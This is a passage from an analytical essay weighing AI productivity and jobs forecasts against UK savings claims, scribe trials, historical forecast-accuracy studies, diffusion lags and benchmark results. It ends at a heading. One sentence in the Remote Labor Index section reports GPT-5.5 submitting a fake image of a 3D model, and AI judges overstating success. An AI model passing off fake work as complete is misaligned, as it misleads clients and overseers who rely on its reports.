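The largest claim came from the NHS. In October 2025 the health department announced that a Copilot trial with more than 30,000 staff at 90 organisations had saved 43 minutes per person per day. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"* points out that staff estimated the savings themselves and that the department never published its method. The announcement also mentioned savings of up to 400,000 hours a month, roughly what 30,000 people would save in 19 working days at that rate.

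Measured savings are much smaller. In experiments at private companies, researchers gave Copilot to randomly chosen office workers and used software records to measure what changed. Workers with access spent an average of 12 minutes less on email per week. They replied to as many email threads, joined as many Teams meetings and completed as many Word documents as colleagues without Copilot. The 12 minutes is not the total saving, because the average includes people who hardly used the tool and email is only one of its uses, but it is hard to reconcile with 43 minutes a day.

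Australia's government ran a comparable trial of Copilot in the first half of 2024, with about 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency surveyed and interviewed participants and published an evaluation that October. Participants thought Copilot could save them up to an hour on tasks such as summarising documents and writing first drafts, but only about a third used it every day. The results have the same weakness as the British ones because they depend on users' estimates.

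### Why minutes saved need not become money saved

In a hypothetical benefits office, 100 case officers each cost £45,000 a year and together decide 10,000 cases, so each case costs £450 in staff costs. The office buys Copilot for £300 per person, and it saves each officer 26 minutes a day.

| What happens to the saved time | Cases decided | Annual cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager leaves six posts vacant | 10,000 | £4.26 million | £426 |
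| All 100 officers stay and decide more cases | 10,600 | £4.53 million | £427 |
| All 100 stay, and the time goes on longer emails and extra checks | 10,000 | £4.53 million | £453 |

Only the first manager has any money to return to the Treasury. The second has made the office more productive, and claimants wait less, but spending has risen slightly. In the third office, officers could truthfully report saving 26 minutes a day even though each decision became more expensive.

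Offices often cannot turn the time saved into job cuts. In a team of eight, saving 26 minutes a day each frees less than half a post, so the manager cannot cut the post of someone who handles appeals. Nor can the team use the time to complete more cases if those cases are waiting for something else, such as a medical report. Drafting decision letters faster then only adds to the letters awaiting a decision.

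Ministers said in 2025 that a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion would be cashable, meaning it would reduce spending, but they gave no percentage (Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025)). Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) reports that Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the £45 billion a huge amount because most government money goes on salaries and infrastructure. To save that much, the government would have to employ fewer people or build less.

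### AI note-taking in health care

Doctors' notes look like a more promising target than office email because American doctors spend so many hours in electronic records. Software called an "ambient scribe" listens to an appointment and drafts the note, which the doctor checks and signs. Researchers can time the work using the record system's logs rather than rely on doctors' guesses.

At the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Their results, published in 2025, cover about 72,000 appointments. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on each note by nearly 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about a third of appointments.

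The Permanente Medical Group, which employs thousands of doctors in northern California, reported on a far larger rollout the same year. It estimated that scribes had saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in about 2.5 million appointments, or about 22 seconds per appointment. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would gain about seven minutes, which is not enough time to see another patient.

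Scribes seem to do more for how doctors feel. In a randomised trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, Majid Afshar and colleagues found that those with a scribe became less exhausted and less detached from their work. If fewer doctors quit or cut their hours as a result, a health service could save a good deal on recruitment and temporary staff, but the trial lasted only 24 weeks, which is too short to show whether that happens.

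The strongest British result comes from a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which measured patients seen as well as time. Clinicians using an AI scribe spent 23.5% more of their time interacting directly with patients, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. A gain of that size would be worth far more than 22 seconds. However, the study did not assign doctors at random, and the number of patients seen also depends on who turns up and whether there are free beds.

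The savings will go to different groups in different countries, as they did with electronic records. More detailed notes may again let American hospitals charge insurers more, whereas most NHS hospital doctors earn a salary, so the NHS would benefit mainly from shorter waiting lists.

### Old computer systems, scarce skills and rising staff numbers

In June 2026, *Rewiring the state* (2026), by Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, listed "hype" as one of four barriers to better digital government. Its example was the official estimate of a £45 billion saving, which it called "supposed". The MPs thought such figures confused and demoralised civil servants, and led them to expect rewards for over-optimism.

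Old computer systems were another of the four. The 2025 review had estimated that 28% of central government's systems were out of date, up from 26% a year earlier, and that the share reached 60% to 70% in some police forces and NHS trusts. An AI model can draft a reply to a pensioner in seconds, but it cannot correct her payments if her record is in a system that other software cannot reach. Pension Credit caseworkers already have this problem without AI. People can apply online, but the caseworkers have to retype the answers into several older systems.

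Officials do not know which systems to replace first. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) summarises their explanation that the 2024 data were incomplete and out of date, and that a system's age and condition were poor indicators of how much inefficiency it caused. In October the government promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on old systems. Calculating a net saving also requires knowing the cost, but according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government also admitted that it could not publish annual figures for what departments spend on digital change.

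Skilled staff are scarce as well. Digital specialists made up 5.5% of the civil service in April 2025, and the government wants 10% by 2030. It has to compete with companies that pay technical architects about £30,000 a year more. The department in charge postponed most of its responses to the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations on AI from early 2026 to autumn or later (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)). Ministers abolished the department in July.

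The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026) examined six projects at the Department for Work and Pensions, including one that uses AI to prevent interruptions to child maintenance payments. The auditors found "indications of positive impact" on service and productivity, but wanted the department to share its lessons more effectively.

The AI trials have not visibly reduced staff numbers. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (Dunton, 2026) cites the National Audit Office's count of 6.2 million public employees at the end of 2025, up from 5.6 million six years earlier. The government has no target for the size of the civil service and limits administrative budgets instead, as the Institute for Government had recommended. A department that shrinks to meet its budget may credit AI for job cuts it might have made anyway.

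The closest thing to a record of actual savings is HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), in which departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies for 2025–26. They attributed £366 million, or 4%, to technology, a category that includes automation, online services and switching off old systems. For example, the tax authority saved about £26 million by dropping unneeded software licences and retiring old systems, which required no AI. Technology probably contributed more than £366 million, because the Treasury counts some digital projects as service redesign and NHS England reported nearly £2 billion without a breakdown. The workforce category, worth £1.9 billion, combines job cuts with pay restraint and does not list savings from AI separately. Departments supplied all these figures, and the National Audit Office has not audited them.

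### What would show by 2035 that the forecast was right

The official estimate of £45 billion a year in net savings from digital technology, at 2025 prices, has no target date, so it cannot be tested as a forecast. If the date were 2035, and savings lasted once made, departments would need to add an average of £4.5 billion in new annual savings every year for ten years. That is about twelve times the £366 million they attributed to technology in 2025–26. Their current plans are far less ambitious. The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* projects savings of almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29 from efficiencies of every kind.

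If the gains instead come as better or faster services, they should appear in the official index of public service productivity, which compares what services deliver with the staff, goods and equipment they use. The index rose 0.6% in 2025, according to HM Treasury (2026). At that pace it would be about 6% higher by 2035 even without a further boost from AI. The £45 billion is at least 4% of public spending, so a total rise of 10% or more would be good evidence for the estimate, especially if productivity rose most in the services that used AI most. A rise of only 4% would not be good evidence, because the NHS is still recovering from the fall in its productivity during the pandemic.

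The Tony Blair Institute's forecast is easier to test. It predicts savings of £34 billion a year by 2034 at the latest, equal to about 13% of the £260 billion that the public sector spent on staff in 2024–25. For the forecast to prove correct, public services would have to do the same work for about 13% less in staff costs, after allowing for pay rises. The £10 billion in savings predicted by 2029 can be checked sooner.

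## What studies of hundreds of past forecasts found

Most of the forecasts described so far are well known because they were bold, so they may have been less accurate than average. Several researchers have avoided this problem by collecting large numbers of forecasts and counting how many came true. In the studies of general technology forecasts, more than half of the predictions failed.

### American forecasts from 1890 to 1940

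Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. This count is generous because it includes predictions that were still unfulfilled and could remain so for a long time.

Wise found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. This makes sense because a forecast of effects usually also depends on capability and adoption.

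People with general technical knowledge were at best slightly more accurate than others, and knowledge of the particular field made no difference. People who predicted that things would stay the same were wrong about as often as people who predicted change.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) uses a panel's ratings to evaluate the list. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 meaning "Okay" and 3 meaning "Not Yet". A forecast passed if its average rating was 2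 or lower.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The rule was fairly strict when judges disagreed. If five judges rated a forecast 2 and three rated it 3, it failed with an average of 2.4, even though most of the panel thought the innovation had arrived.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these ...". Muehlhauser considers a weaker reading, but thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. Kahn and Wiener also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one, or 83%. They must have thought the innovations on the first list were more likely than that, so they were very overconfident.

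Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Albright argues that forecasters did better on computers and communications because these were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend, while hibernation had no comparable trend.

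AI is part of computing, the field where past forecasts have a good record. But a forecaster could correctly predict that businesses everywhere would use computers and still be badly wrong about how many clerks they would employ.

### Mullins's 435 forecasts

Mullins covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The researchers extracted 769 forecasts, each for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by governments and international bodies. They established the outcomes of 435. About 35% of those were correct, allowing dates to be off by up to 30% of the forecast period.

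| | Correct forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Extending a measured trend | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend by judgement | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Computer and mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |
| **By subject** | | |
| Population | 56 of 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 of 25 | 40% |
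| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% |

Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion and that economic forecasts are the least accurate. The economic result is based on eight documents. One of them, a model of the world economy by Wassily Leontief and colleagues, got 4 of 16 forecasts right. Economic forecasts may have done badly partly because they mostly relied on scenarios, which did poorly in general.

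The 16% result for experts is much weaker evidence than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study and so nearly all reflect a single group. The result for the top method, extending measured trends, also depends heavily on one document. In a NASA report on space, 19 of 28 forecasts made this way were right. In the other two documents that used the method, 19 of 50 were right, or 38%, the same as for models.

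The experts' forecasts succeeded 16% of the time, less than the 21% expected from random guessing, although Mullins states that every method beat guessing. Mullins tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and treated a failure to show that as a sign that the method was better. An appendix lists one fewer success for the experts, and with that count their results are significantly worse than guessing by the usual standard.

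Success rates were nearly the same at every horizon: 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But a tolerance of 30% is much easier to meet over a long horizon because it allows a wider range of dates. Mullins's imaginary guesser picks dates within a 59-year span. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window for being correct, so the guesser has a 7/59, or 12%, chance of hitting it. For a thirty-year forecast the window is 19 years and the chance is 32%. The ten-year forecasts therefore succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would, but the long-range forecasts did little better than guessing. This is mildly encouraging for ten-year forecasts about AI, although the sample contains only 47 forecasts of that length.

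Forecasters who got the date wrong were about as likely to predict it too late as too early. Forecasts based on measured trends missed by 5.4 years on average. The RAND experts missed by ten years, and the events they predicted tended to happen about six years before the date they gave. Mullins could calculate these errors only for 236 forecasts whose events had happened, so the average leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, whose events never happened.

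Mullins's company, then called the Tauri Group, had earlier studied 300 forecasts about technology alone. Fye and colleagues reported that the short-term forecasts in that study were more accurate than the long-term ones. This does not conflict with Mullins's results, since Mullins had no short-term forecasts to compare. The two studies' findings about experts do conflict. In the earlier study, experts foresaw the most events that eventually happened, even if they misjudged the timing, so Fye and colleagues thought experts were best at predicting *whether* something would happen. In Mullins's sample, only a third of the events that experts forecast had happened at all, compared with two-thirds of those forecast from measured trends.

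Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but their data did not show why.

### How accurate official job projections have been

None of these studies looked mainly at jobs. The longest record of job forecasts being checked comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has reviewed its own occupational projections for decades.

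The Bureau of Labor Statistics has usually been right about the direction of change. Veneri (1997) found that its projections for 1995 had the correct direction for all nine major occupational groups but were too low for six. Rosenthal (1999) judged in *The quality of BLS projections* that the Bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. The Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that its projections for 2012 to 2022 were right 77% of the time about whether a group would grow or shrink.

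That is less impressive than it sounds, because most occupations grow when the economy does. Predicting whether an occupation will grow faster than total employment is harder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics got this right 52% of the time for 2008 to 2018, which is about as good as chance.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also compares its projections with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its present share of jobs. If nurses hold 10% of jobs, the Bureau projects 11%, and the actual figure turns out to be 12%, the Bureau's error is one percentage point and the naive model's is two. Adding up these errors across all occupations shows whether the Bureau's projections were more accurate than assuming that shares stay the same. In a similar comparison for industries from 2014 to 2024, the Bureau beat the naive model in health care and in professional and business services, but did worse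 in leisure and hospitality. It also did worse for federal employment, projecting 2.3 million employees when the naive model gave 2.9 million and the actual number was 3 million.

The most common error is to predict too little change. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, calculates that the mix of jobs has changed two to three times as much as the Bureau projected. Technology caused the largest misses. The Bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. It also expected employment in retail sales to hold steady, but the number of jobs fell after 2014. If change in the decade to 2034 were also two to three times as large as projected, the projected 3.9% fall in office and administrative jobs would become a fall of about 8% to 12%. That would be painful for clerks, but still far smaller than the loss of half of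 all entry-level office jobs.

These errors can carry over into other people's forecasts. Bishop and Carter, in *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?*, recall that some analysts in the early 1980s relied partly on the Bureau's figures to predict that low-skilled jobs would grow faster than high-skilled ones. Managerial and professional jobs then grew faster than most.

### Recent forecasts of what AI can do

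Since 2021, forecasters have tended to expect too little of AI, the opposite of Herbert Simon's mistake. The evidence for this is unusually good because the forecasters gave probabilities on questions with clear outcomes.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered questions about threats to humanity. Some questions concerned standard tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

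| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times, so a forecaster who gives that figure is not necessarily wrong when the event happens. But four such surprises are hard to explain as bad luck. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about 32,000 to one against all four results. The questions were closely related, though, and a single mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress could account for all of them.

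The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underrate all technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but it did not beat that rule either.

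Earlier contests had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low. Machine-learning researchers had corrected themselves by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

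People who expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The median forecast was too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual score of 82%) and slightly too high on a programming test (88% against 81%).

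The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

By 2026 AI was progressing faster than even recent forecasts had predicted. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters how long a programming task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. (The evaluation group METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.) The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey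 had closed.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, at 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected that proof in 2035.

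Todd, who was on the panel, blames some of his errors on comparing gains in test scores by percentage points. Scores tend to follow the S-shaped curve that Christensen and Horn used for online courses. On that curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is roughly equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to equate it with a rise from 10% to 12%. The curve works better for test scores than for online courses because a test has a known maximum score, whereas nobody knew what share of courses could move online.

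Todd finds that company leaders were the only group to expect too much of AI, and only slightly. Advances they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. That record supports Amodei's judgement of the technology more than his forecast for jobs. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

But these forecasts cover at most four years, and all come from a period when AI was improving quickly. A researcher scoring past forecasts of machine intelligence in 1985 would have found them far too optimistic, and might have advised forecasters to predict later dates.

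### Why the success rates are hard to compare

A success rate depends partly on how the researchers interpret vague forecasts. Mullins's team found that 41% of its forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. In 1964, for example, the RAND experts predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so they presumably meant something else. Mullins recorded an error of 42 years and excluded the forecast from the statistical tests as an outlier. Albright's judges disagreed most about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe many different things.

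The choice of forecasts matters even more. Someone who predicts that most of the world's people will still live in Asia in 2000 will have a better record than someone who predicts human hibernation, without being a better forecaster. The economist Bryan Caplan got a score of 100% from Luu, mainly because he makes very conservative predictions and bets against rash ones. Mullins also had to drop 43% of the usable forecasts because the team lacked the time or information to check them. If the vaguest forecasts were the hardest to check, the 35% success rate applies to the clearer ones.

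Lenient judging can completely change the result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct, counting 115 of 147 as right and another 12 as "essentially" right. Luu checked the same list and put the share at 7%. Luu may have marked harshly, but the gap is so wide that forecasters' scores for their own predictions are very weak evidence of accuracy.

A forecast can also change what happens. Vanston, in *Better Forecasts*, argues that the best forecasts often fail because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) does not treat accuracy as essential either, but its reason is that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. If governments responded to Amodei's warning and kept unemployment low, his forecast would score badly even though the warning was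 useful. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If enough medical students had followed Hinton's advice, the number of radiologists would have fallen, and he might have got credit for a decline that his software did not cause.

Forecasters can excuse a failed warning by saying that people acted on it and prevented the harm, but readers can check whether anyone did. In 1964 the Triple Revolution committee warned that automation would cause mass unemployment and asked for a guaranteed income for every family. Congress never enacted one, and unemployment fell anyway.

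## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, while Amodei expects AI to change it far faster. Only some of the reasons earlier technologies spread slowly apply to AI.

### Why factories gained so late from electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. Yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, who made electrification the standard example of a technology whose benefits came slowly.

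In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The walls had to be strong enough to support all this, and machines stood wherever a belt could reach them. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners often just added electric motors to this arrangement, and each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The large gains came later, when every machine got its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order the work required, and stop one department without stopping the others.

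Factory owners waited to switch to electricity because their working steam factories were already paid for, and replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity from power stations was also expensive until about the First World War. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

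David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had reason to hire more carefully and keep good workers. Investment was also strong.

David (2000) thought computers would follow a similar path. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* argues that a technology with uses throughout the economy needs new equipment, skills, laws and forms of organisation, which typically take "decades, rather than years". American total factor productivity grew by only 0.11% a year between 1988 and 1996, when many offices already had computers, and picked up soon afterwards. But one good analogy does not establish a general rule. The economist Paul Krugman points out that the computer boom faded disappointingly early,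 and that the great surge in productivity after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred adoption dates from the shape of each country's growth curve for a technology. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started late. For steam and motor ships, they estimated adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

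The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was 47 years. That lag has been shrinking for two centuries, and a technology invented ten years later than another arrived 4.3 years faster on average. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
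|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Extending their trend line to a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, gives a lag of about eight years. The result depends heavily on which year is treated as the invention date. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch but electric cars from a 1973 prototype, which gives electric cars a lag of 37 years. Researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s, and counting from then would give AI a long lag too.

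These lags also measure arrival, which can come long before heavy use. The 4G figure counts people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how much people use them has widened. The historical record is therefore good evidence that AI will reach most countries quickly, but much weaker evidence of how soon a typical employer will depend on it.

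### AI as a "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known argument for a slow transition. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but "on the timescale of decades".

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, developers turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up the first stage but may do little to speed up the last. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. They also argue that in competitive fields such as law, productivity gains can intensify the contest without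 benefiting society. For instance, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the case may take just as long.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

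The ChatGPT example also shows that better product design can quickly remove a barrier to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users didn't need new skills or a new law for this to happen.

Their thesis is also hard to test. They write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, and they decline to describe the world of 2035. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that a gradual start does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. That is right, because software that will eventually replace accountants and software that will only assist them could both have small effects in their first few years.

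### Four reasons to expect faster change

An office worker with a laptop needs no new equipment to use AI. The data centres are new and expensive, but each serves millions of customers, as a power station does. Factory owners had to wait for cheap electricity and then rebuild their factories. Offices already have the connection, but just as factories had to be rebuilt, offices have to change how they work, including their record systems, job descriptions and rules about who signs what. American hospitals computerised their records within a decade but still have no clear savings, mostly because of obstacles of this kind.

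More than a billion people already use AI, so its early spread has been exceptionally fast. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2025 that ChatGPT, after reaching 100 million users in only two months, apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. Growth has continued since, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much work they do with AI.

AI could also replace labour in many industries at once, though that alone would not be new. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. Factories employed about as many Americans in 1929 as in 1919 while producing far more, and the growing workforce found jobs in shops, offices and other services. AI differs from electrification because it affects many of those services too, although nursing, building and repair work are less exposed for now.

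The last argument is that AI may speed up its own development. AI companies already use their models to write code and do some of their research. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, considers this central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important obstacles lie outside the technology, so improving the technology cannot remove them. They concede, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

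Their reply is convincing for medical licensing and legal liability but weaker where the obstacle is technical. British caseworkers, for example, retype pension applications into several old systems because the systems are not connected. An AI agent that could reliably use those systems through their screens, as a clerk does, would make connecting them unnecessary.

### What AI could do by late 2026

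AI capability is still rising quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend. The index is useful for comparing models, but its points do not correspond to any amount of work.

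METR's main measure is more intuitive. It is the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, as Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains. METR reported in 2025 that the best model could handle tasks of about an hour, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by late 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept pace. But employers usually need a success rate above 50%, and at 80% the best model in the spring of 2026 could handle only tasks of about three hours.

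The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to test whether AI can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It contains 240 projects representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's and decide whether it meets the standard a client would expect.

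In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Fable 5, a predecessor of the current Claude model, had reached 15.8%. Some of the improvement came from the set-up. According to the Chinese technology site 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a second agent now acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

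The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or $600 each on average. As a rough estimate, if Fable 5 spent the full $150 every time and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, which is more than the average project was worth. At a 50% success rate, the cost would fall to $300, or half the average value. Clients could therefore ignore AI for years and then switch quite suddenly.

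They would also have to pay someone to check the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model. The index's results also don't support applying METR's trend outside software, because projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI.

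Even a very high score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A working designer also has to find out what the client wants, which may change halfway through.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Surveys give widely different estimates of how many firms use AI. The US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to almost 10% in August 2025. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reported in early 2026 that about 70% of firms used AI. Their figure is higher partly because they asked about AI use more broadly.

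Measures of how much people use AI are much lower. In the same survey, executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation based on the essay, cites an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

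The two kinds of measure can change independently because a person can start using AI without the firm changing anything. Suppose every accountant at a firm uses a chatbot to draft emails. The firm counts as an adopter, but it still takes ten days to close its books, with the same staff and approvals. A second firm uses software to match invoices as they arrive, has two people investigate the exceptions, and closes its books in a day. Only the second firm has reorganized its work, as factory owners did when they moved their machines.

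Reorganisation has probably gone furthest in software. The labour economist Guy Berger writes in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* that AI has significantly changed how developers work, yet their share of American employment has risen over the past year. He expects change to take "years and probably decades" overall, with sudden shifts in particular occupations at different times. Freelance work may be seeing such a shift. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies benefit if clients believe this.

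### Why a quiet expansion is weak evidence

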